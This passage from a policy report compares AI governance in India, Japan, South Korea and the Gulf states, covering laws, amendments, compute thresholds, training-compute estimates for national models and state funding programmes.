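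The argument has several weak points, some of which appear in the government's own documents. One of the main laws the committee relied on, the data protection act, will not take full effect until 13 May 2027. The committee also admitted that the Information Technology Act does not make clear how its categories apply to AI developers. This matters because the Act protects "intermediaries", which carry other people's content, from liability for that content. A chatbot writes its own answers, and the committee doubted that the immunity would cover many such systems.

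In the summer session of 2026, Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament, asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries. A junior minister replied that it depends on the service and what the system does, as Nadkarni recounts. Eight months after the guidelines came out, developers still could not be sure which duties applied to them.

Existing law also tends to apply after someone has been harmed. That may be adequate for a defamatory video, which a court can order a platform to remove. It is much less useful once people have downloaded an open-weight model that helps them attack computer networks. Technical tools can help here, but Indian law does not require developers to install them.

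### The turn towards a law in 2026

On 19 December 2025 the government told parliament that a single AI law was unnecessary at that stage. The first sign of change came in April 2026, when the new governance group prepared to push for one legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 11 June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the world had changed too much since the Act of 2000.

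He gave that interview one day before the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so the order cannot explain his change of mind. It did give officials another argument, however. In IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), Krishnan observed that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the cut-off also led the government to start work on a strategy for domestically controlled computing infrastructure. India moved towards both more regulation and more self-reliance that summer, which suggests that its officials see the two as compatible.

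On 9 July Krishnan announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting new rules. The guidelines had left new laws for the long term, but the ministry reached the drafting stage within about eight months. Nadkarni noted in August that the form and scope of the rules were still undecided.

Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within 30 days. It would cover safety and security, a "human-first" approach, training for workers, inclusion and limits on harm, and industry would play a large part in carrying out the rules. The list does not include a register of large training runs or a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, though either could fit under "safety and security". On 23 October he went further, arguing that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation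 paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had prompted the change.

The ministry did not publish the consultation paper within the 30 days. On 6 December it attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be adding stronger provisions on such models, or they may be struggling to keep up. If they wait for progress to slow, the delay could be long. The paper will only open a consultation, and the ministry must then draft the rules, so Indian developers are unlikely to face a binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities before 2027.

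## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan, unlike India, has an AI law. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Under the Act, the state must support AI and companies are expected to cooperate, but there are no fines. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would impose binding duties on providers of the most capable models and penalise those that disobey official orders.

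### How the Act works

The Act is a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and gives the government tasks but leaves detailed rules to other laws. It created a headquarters of the prime minister and the whole cabinet to draw up a national Basic Plan for AI. A company's only direct duty is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japanese statutes often use such wording for unenforceable duties.

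Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines, which it adopted on 19 December 2025. Under these voluntary guidelines, developers should make their systems sufficiently safe, manage risks throughout the systems' lives and be open with the people affected.

Under Article 16 the government can gather information about AI, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures". If a company won't explain how it tested a model, officials can ask again or offer advice, but they cannot fine the company.

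A working group reviewing the Act acknowledged in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group did not name the businesses or identify the inquiries. Its admission weakens a Japanese expert's claim to Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance as an order. Foreign companies may feel less pressure to follow such guidance, but the group's disclosures don't show whether the uncooperative businesses were foreign.

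In February 2024 a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a stricter bill that would have imposed safety duties, backed by penalties, on designated developers of large models. The government chose a promotion law instead, and an important reason was its wish to build an AI industry. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the choice to Japan's low private investment in AI, which ranked twelfth in the world in a Stanford index, and to a fear that strict rules would discourage experiments.

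### The pressure that remains

Officials could probably name a business publicly after a serious infringement, according to Japanese news reports cited by the Future of Privacy Forum. This would hurt a company that depends on Japanese customers more than it would hurt a foreign developer with little business in Japan.

Government contracts give the state more influence, especially over national developers. Companies that supply the state with generative AI must already test their systems before release. The government has given 180,000 of its employees access to its AI platform, GENAI, and wants to use more Japanese models on it. A Japanese developer that wants this business has a commercial reason to pass the tests, whatever the Act requires.

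Sector laws cover much of the rest. In February 2025 the government's expert panel, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, recommended leaving AI in essential services to each industry's existing laws. It also advised the government to keep studying new rules after the Act passed. The 2026 amendment uses the Act's provision for a review if circumstances change.

### Free training data

Japan made a more concrete concession to developers long before the promotion law. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone copy a work without permission if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The article lists data analysis as an example. A company that copies a million novels to extract statistical patterns generally needs no licence, even if it will sell the resulting model. Unlike the EU's exception for commercial text and data mining, Article 30-4 gives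 copyright owners no general right to opt out.

The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which interprets the law, gave examples in guidance in March 2024. A developer cannot rely on the exception to copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis, or to train a model intended partly to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. The exception also does not protect a user who generates and publishes a close copy of someone's drawing.

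Article 30-4 predates ChatGPT by almost four years, so legislators did not write it to create today's national developers, and it also helps foreign companies that train models in Japan. It still offers a rough test of the claim that light rules produce an AI industry. Japanese developers had free access to most training data for years and faced no AI-specific penalties, yet the government conceded in July 2026 that Japan's gap with other growing countries in private AI investment had widened by 2025. The gap might have been larger under stricter rules, but permissive law did not stop it from widening.

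Japan's parliament also relaxed a binding privacy rule on 10 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Organisations normally need a person's consent before sharing that person's data. They will no longer need it if the recipient uses the data only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The same law introduces penalties for breaking the exemption's conditions, so legislators were willing to impose enforceable duties when relaxing a rule.

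### What the state pays for general models

The economy ministry's main programme for developers is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. A ministry official, 鶴岡 (2025), explains in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* that it has helped companies and universities obtain computing power, find data and share know-how since February 2024. The official presents it as a response to Japan's dependence on foreign digital services, which contributed to a deficit of ¥6.7 trillion in 2024.

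In the first round the ministry promised ¥8.4 billion (about $57 million at the time) to seven developers, including the start-ups Sakana AI, Stockmark and Preferred Elements, the University of Tokyo and the National Institute of Informatics. It committed far more to the computing centres that developers rent. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies, most of it for Sakura Internet, and a month later up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. This money also benefits customers who never train a general model.

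The first round produced several language models. Preferred Elements and Stockmark each trained one with 100 billion parameters. The National Institute of Informatics built a larger one, with 172 billion parameters, from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens and released its weights in December 2024. The institute reported that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was by then two years old.

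By the estimate used for Sarvam's model, the institute's training run took

6 × (1.72 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The money therefore bought skills and Japanese-language models, but no substitute for the American systems that became unavailable in June 2026.

### Robots and industry

Japan's newer plans focus more on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and "vertical AI", which companies build for a single field such as shipbuilding or drug discovery. The government calls these two kinds of AI its "winning strategy" because Japanese factories hold data that foreign developers lack.

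Planned funding is much larger than in GENIAC's first round. The economy ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside ¥387.3 billion for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and physical AI together, without showing how much would go to general language models. In December 2025 the ministry was also planning about ¥1 trillion of support over five years for a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, to develop a very large model for use in robots.

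The government also projects ¥23.1 trillion of investment in vertical AI and ¥10.5 trillion in physical AI by fiscal 2040. Those figures include private money, so they don't show how large the subsidy is.

This emphasis changes the safety risks. A specialised model for a shipyard is less likely than a frontier model to help someone plan a cyberattack, but a robot can injure people nearby. Product and workplace safety law is better suited to that danger than tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

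### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan treated low use of AI by Japanese people and companies as the main problem and encouraged them to "try it out first". For safety, it relied on the voluntary guidelines, Article 16 studies and a larger AI safety institute.

The government meant to revise the plan about once a year but released a new draft after six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the early revision to rapid advances in AI and reports that officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks. The revised plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), dates from July.

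Both plans aim to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". In the second, the government goes further on safety by promising to carry out Article 16 studies more quickly, test frontier models for threats to national security, and review its rules, including the AI Act, "proactively and continuously". The first plan did not promise to review the Act, which had then been fully in force for less than four months.

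The July plan also shows how much Japan depends on foreign developers. The government wants to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its critical systems, but no Japanese developer has a model comparable to Mythos. It also wants to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. Hedging could serve both aims, but for now Japan will rely for its cyber defences partly on companies it may soon regulate.

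### The AI Safety Institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In the first Basic Plan, the government promised to expand the institute's staff "immediately" to about double its current size, using Britain's institute, with about 200 people, as a benchmark. In the second plan, it again promised more technical staff but dropped the doubling target. The first plan did not give the Japanese institute's headcount, and neither plan reports how many people it had hired, so readers cannot tell from the plans whether the government kept its first promise.

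The ruling party wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to test frontier models before release. In its December 2025 proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (自由民主党, 2025), the party envisaged the institute working with other public and private organisations at first and later building its own testing capacity. It also urged the institute to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

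Access under such agreements would still depend on the developers' goodwill and, as the June cut-off showed, on US officials. A larger staff would help Japan test the models it can obtain, but would not give it a right to access the others.

### The amendment of November 2026

The review the government promised in July began in the autumn. *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that a new council chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, put the AI Act on its agenda on 22 October. A working group first met on 28 October, heard from six companies on 11 November and circulated an outline on 18 November. A government panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November.

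The working group focused on AI that someone could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also focused on AI that might cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of sufficiently capable services would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The government could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders. The AI Safety Institute would also have a larger role.

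A company would not face a penalty for poor safeguards alone, but only if it refused an official request for information or an instruction to improve. This would fix the weakness in Article 16 that the companies' refusals exposed. Much would still depend on officials noticing a problem, which is hard without skilled testers.

*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Jiji, confirms the main duties but doesn't give the penalty amounts. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) describes fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), inspections, and prison terms of up to a year. If that figure is correct, the fine would be small for the largest developers, and they would probably worry more about an order to change a service.

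Foreign providers would fall under the law if enough people in Japan used their services. The outline contains no compute threshold or other numerical test of capability. The group is considering exempting services that are low-risk by design, such as those that serve one narrow purpose. This could exclude many of the vertical models that Japan subsidises. The duties fall on those who provide AI services, so it is unclear how the law would treat a developer that publishes open weights but runs no service.

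The companies disagreed about how strict the rules should be. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including risk reports every six months. It asked Japan to accept reports that companies already file under the Hiroshima Process, an international code of conduct for AI developers. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before release.

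SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese language models, asked the government to limit reporting to what was necessary and to protect trade secrets. It also asked that foreign services follow the same rules, because otherwise companies operating in Japan would carry more of the burden. It therefore wanted equal treatment rather than no rules. Sakana AI's submission is not public, so SB Intuitions may not be typical.

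### Whether soft law is tightening

Within five months of the second Basic Plan, officials working on the amendment had identified the risks they wanted to cover, consulted companies and outlined enforceable duties. They said these duties were needed because voluntary cooperation had failed in some cases. This supports the argument that a government should start with soft law, learn where companies comply, and write binding rules only where they do not.

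But no frontier developer has a new legal duty yet. Faisal expects the government to submit the bill during the 2027 parliamentary session, which usually opens in mid-January. Even if it does so on the first day, that will be about nine months after Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Parliament must then pass the bill, and officials must define which models it covers.

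Japan is still loosening other rules. The government plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to allow wider use of AI (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*). News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that a separate council aims to recommend changes around May 2027 to rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles. These reforms need not conflict with the amendment. A government can let hospitals use AI for more tasks while requiring the developer of a frontier model to guard against cyberattacks. The working group takes this view and kept the existing policy that regulating AI development and use as such is inappropriate.

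The amendment is a weak test of whether Japan would burden its own developers for the sake of safety. Jiji's report suggests that officials have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and the Japanese models that GENIAC first supported are far less capable than those companies' systems. If SB Intuitions or Noetra, the robot-model developer, built a model capable enough to qualify, officials would face the harder choice of whether to apply the new duties to a developer the state had funded.

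## South Korea: a binding law with a delayed start

South Korea already has the kind of law that Japan's working group is still drafting. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and since 22 January 2026 the Act has placed safety duties on developers of very large models. But the government put off most enforcement for at least a year, and it set the compute threshold so high that Korea's national models probably fall well below it. The government has also run a contest to build a national model and now plans a far more expensive attempt at a frontier one.

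### What the Act requires

Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes the AI industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an assessment for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Act's binding duties cover high-impact AI, generative AI and what officials call "high-performance" AI.

High-impact AI can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring. A company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide, as the law firm Cooley explains. If it is, the company must explain the system's results, draw up a plan to protect users, let people supervise the system and intervene, and keep records of its safety measures. In January the government believed that no Korean service yet qualified, according to *South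 Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The government counted only fully automated systems, so self-driving cars could be among the first to qualify.

The labelling duties affect many more companies. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI and must clearly mark images, video or audio that people could mistake for real. Other AI-generated content can carry an invisible label in its metadata. Personal and non-commercial use is exempt.

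Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and may have to report the results to the ministry. Newsis' *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026) gives three criteria for this category: the system must be trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology, and threaten grave harm to basic rights. A system has to meet all three, so officials cannot use the last two to add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

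The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about AI, or a large foreign provider without a local office that fails to appoint a Korean agent. A frontier developer that neglects its risk assessment would first receive an order to correct this, and could be fined only if it disobeyed. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

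### K-EXAONE and the compute threshold

One of the best-known Korean models shows how high the threshold is. LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the industrial group LG, presented K-EXAONE in January 2026 after developing it with government support. The model has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) puts the training data at 11 trillion tokens. By the estimate used for the Indian and Japanese models, the training run took

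6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP.

LG reports the same figure. K-EXAONE therefore used about 1.5 percent of the compute that would bring it under the Act's frontier duties. LG would have had to train a model of this design on roughly 725 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

Even if all 236 billion parameters were used for every token, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still less than a sixth of the threshold. LG's figure covers only the main training run, whereas the Act counts cumulative compute. But the later stages, which trained the model to follow instructions and solve problems, would have needed about 65 times as much compute as the main run to reach the threshold.

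K-EXAONE has a successor, and other Korean teams have also built newer models. The state's supply of chips gives a rough idea of how large these could be. In the second half of 2026 each remaining team in the national contest was due to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 can perform at most about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that LG used for K-EXAONE. If a team ran all its chips for six months at 40 percent of that speed, it would reach about

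1,000 × (1.8 × 10^15) × (1.6 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is just over a quarter of the threshold. A team could exceed it only by adding several times as many chips of its own or training for much longer.

Korean officials described the frontier duties as a world first, although the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply five months earlier, in August 2025. The Korean duties had little immediate effect because the government believed, when the Act came into force, that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Foreign models may have qualified since, as the government made that judgement before Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview. Korea's frontier rule is binding, but it places no extra duties on K-EXAONE and probably none on the other national models.

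### The grace period and the first amendments

The government announced the grace period after businesses complained that they were not ready. In December 2025 Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98 percent did not feel prepared to comply. At least one lawmaker wanted to delay the Act until January 2029. The ministry was partly responsible, because it had promised a draft of the detailed rules by the end of June 2025 but did not publish one until 8 September, less than five months before the Act took effect.

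During the grace period, the ministry runs a help desk to advise companies. The ministry can still investigate or fine them in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US Commerce Department's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore faces little pressure until something goes wrong.

No extension of the grace period had been reported by early December 2026. Its first year ends on 21 January 2027, and officials have reserved the right to extend the period if market conditions or international standards justify it. Lee recommends that the government instead phase in enforcement and raise the fines.

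Legislators have amended the Act, though not its frontier duties. Changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. The changes also provide support for people who struggle to use AI (이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). Another amendment, which Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a central hub. The purchasing and data-sharing rules help Korean developers find customers and data.

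*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could close the gap left by the compute threshold, because a model can be dangerous without being very large. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, may do. A third would loosen the Act by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty.

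Business groups want more relief. In late October the Korea Economic Association, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the law. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026).

On 6 November the presidential committee that coordinates AI policy took a position between these demands. It decided that ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' current duties before adding to them. But it called for fast legislation where misuse of AI endangers people's lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee is setting up a task force on superintelligence, which must identify ten additions to the national AI plan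 by June 2027. The Act doesn't cover defence and national security, and the committee wants to consider a separate law for them.

### A contest for the national model

The government launched its national model project in June 2025, six months after the Act passed. It chose five teams, with the goal of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The state would supply chips and data, test the results at intervals and eliminate the weakest teams.

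According to LG's technical report, the chips mattered because Korea was short of AI data centres and processors, which had led its developers to concentrate on models with tens of billions of parameters. With state support, LG built one several times larger. LG also used data from a public agency under the science ministry, which also enforces the AI Basic Act.

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the teams led by NC AI and by Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company. It then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to compete with LG, SK Telecom and another start-up, Upstage. The four submitted new models for a second evaluation in August, which gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' ratings (15 from people who work with AI and 10 from the general public).

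The ministry at first announced only which teams had survived. Motif asked for the full results and the other teams agreed, so the ministry published them on 27 August, as 최, 안 and 서 (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
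| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark score. Its model scored 47 on one of the benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and ranked tenth in the world, higher than any other from outside the United States and China (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). Motif scored 4.0 points higher than LG on benchmarks, but 4.8 lower on users' ratings and 2.4 lower on experts' judgement. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif's model was less usable and harder to apply. The ministry was therefore willing to give up some raw capability for other qualities in this round.

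The scoring had no separate category for safety. The ministry praised LG's model for "reliability and risk management", so the experts probably gave safety some weight, but there is no published figure for it. Its effect on the result was small at most. LG had the highest expert score, but it led SK Telecom by only 0.2 points and Upstage by 0.4. Even if that whole lead came from better risk management, a competitor could have made up the difference with a slightly better benchmark result. LG did test K-EXAONE for safety, partly with its own benchmark, but the scoring gave its competitors little reason to invest heavily in such work.

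Like India's IT ministry, the Korean ministry controlled the chips, so it could have made an independent safety test a condition of receiving them, regardless of the Act's threshold. It had not settled the scoring for the third round by early October, so it still had time to add such a test.

### The separate frontier programme

The ministry was already discussing a larger programme when it announced the August results. That month its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". In late September, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reported that the government was reconsidering the project after putting about 200 billion won (roughly $130 million) into it. Critics asked why officials had changed their minds so soon. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, pointed out that American and Chinese models were advancing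 when the project began, and argued that Korea lacked a strategy.

Bae replied that the project would continue alongside a separate frontier programme. He wanted the project to spread Korean AI through industry and the frontier programme to create a "national strategic asset". In the same post he acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). The third evaluation will go ahead in February 2027 and reduce the three teams to two.

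Ryu gave the reasons for the new programme at a briefing in early October (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). Companies and experts had told the ministry that Korea could not catch up by dividing its resources among competing teams. About 1,000 chips per company were too few. He thought Korea could not realistically compete on equal terms with American companies but could come close to the best Chinese models. The frontier programme has much more money than the contest but arguably a more modest target, since the contest aimed for 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

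The target also weakens the case for the programme as protection against another American cut-off, because Korean companies can already download Chinese models for free. The exceptions are the armed forces and other users who cannot rely on those models.

The state planned to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.1 billion, from a new Future Response Fund (이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026)). The ministry's budget proposal for 2027 included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips and 800 billion won for training data (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). These two items total 4.65 trillion won, so they are probably part of the same investment, not additional money. Private investors are supposed to contribute another 11 trillion won.

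At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could give one group a monopoly, and that the government might press businesses to invest. Bae said the ministry had first planned to give the work to the two winners of the national contest. It switched to an open competition because giving the same companies ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. It also replaced grants with an investment that would give the state a share of any returns. Bae had not decided whether to set up a special company for the purpose.

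The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It approved the Future Response Fund but cut the fund's spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won (박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*), so the frontier programme could receive less than the ministry requested. The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027 (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

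This programme could produce the first Korean model that falls under the Act's frontier duties. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 B200 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks, and the newer chips should be faster. The ministry would then have to supervise a developer in which the state had invested trillions of won. The ministry would have a financial reason to find that the model did not meet the other two criteria, both of which leave room for judgement. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict of interest, but Korea's AI Safety Institute also comes under the ministry.

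### An empty law or a foundation

Privacy specialist Kyoungsic Min called the Act's framework largely "an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the draft rules of September 2025. Min points out that the ministry chose not to add to the list of high-impact uses, though it could have, and set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. The ministry itself wrote that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min expects most regulation of AI to come from Korea's privacy law, which has a strong enforcement agency. The final rules kept the high threshold, but the ministry has so far promised only one year of grace, not the several years Min expected.

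Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy at the ministry, defended the Act as a starting point. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," he told reporters in January. His argument has some merit, because the Act already gives officials the power to demand documents, inspect companies and suspend services, and gives the safety institute a legal basis. The government could lower the compute threshold without a new law, since it is set in the enforcement decree, but a higher fine would need the National Assembly's approval.

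But officials have not yet used this foundation to make the safety duties stricter. The two amendments of 2026 mainly support the industry or users, and the November principles discourage new duties for companies except in serious cases. Korea's early start has not so far led to faster progress on enforcement. Japan started with no penalties, but the fines it is considering could be about 30 times Korea's maximum, if Faisal's figure is right.

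South Korea's experience also gives little support to the idea that a country must avoid binding rules to build its own models. The Act passed before the national project began, and all four teams produced new models after it took effect. But the teams never faced the frontier duties or a routine threat of fines, so their success does not show that developers would do as well under a strict law. State-provided chips explain the larger models more directly, at least in LG's case.

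A third criticism, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is that the Act's regulations are too blunt. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* argues that training compute is a poor predictor of risk. ITIF wants lawmakers to drop the compute threshold and have the safety institute test models already in use, monitor failures and publish the results. This proposal could cover more Korean models than the current rule does, although it sounds lighter. The state plans to offer chatbots built on Korean models to as many as 10 million people a day, and a compute threshold doesn't depend on how many people use a model. The institute would, however, have to test open-weight models before release rather than once they are in use.

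## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: state-owned developers

South Korea's science ministry may soon have to supervise a frontier developer in which it also invests. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, that overlap is already normal. State bodies and companies close to the ruling families build the national models, and the officials who write AI rules answer to the same rulers. Neither country had a general AI law to weaken for its developers' benefit, and neither has one now. Both passed relevant laws in 2026, but these cover copyright and public bodies' use of AI, not models' dangerous abilities.

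### Who builds the models and who owns them

The UAE's main developers are in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is part of a government council for advanced technology, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gulf governments take 'business friendly' approach to AI regulation*. The emirate founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which worked with G42, a technology holding company, on the Arabic model Jais and on K2 Think, a model for mathematics, science and code.

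"State-owned" describes G42 less accurately than it does the other two developers, because G42 has outside investors, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion. But its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in one company, HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns most of the company, and the oil company Aramco has a significant minority stake, according to King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon* (2026). HUMAIN took over ALLaM, an Arabic model first developed by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which is also the country's main AI regulator.

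| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | G42 and MBZUAI, with the American chip company Cerebras | August 2023 | 13 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | Trained from scratch |
| ALLaM | SDAIA, later HUMAIN | 2024 | 7 to 70 billion | Mostly Meta's Llama 2 |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
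| Falcon H1 Arabic | TII | January 2026 | 3 to 34 billion | TII's own Falcon H1 |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | January 2026 | 70 billion | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |

Most of these models are open-weight. Jais and the first K2 Think came out under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. TII releases recent Falcon models under its own licence, with a policy that forbids harmful uses. The policy gives TII grounds to complain about misuse but cannot prevent it.

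Falcon 180B was a very large model for a middle power. TII trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the estimate used for the Indian, Japanese and Korean models the run took

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about two and a half times the computing power LG used for K-EXAONE more than two years later, but well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. TII's newer models are smaller. Falcon H1 Arabic combines the usual transformer design, which compares each piece of text with those before it, with Mamba, which keeps a compressed running record and handles long documents with less computation. According to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, TII claimed that the largest version beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both more than a year old by then, on a ranking of Arabic models.

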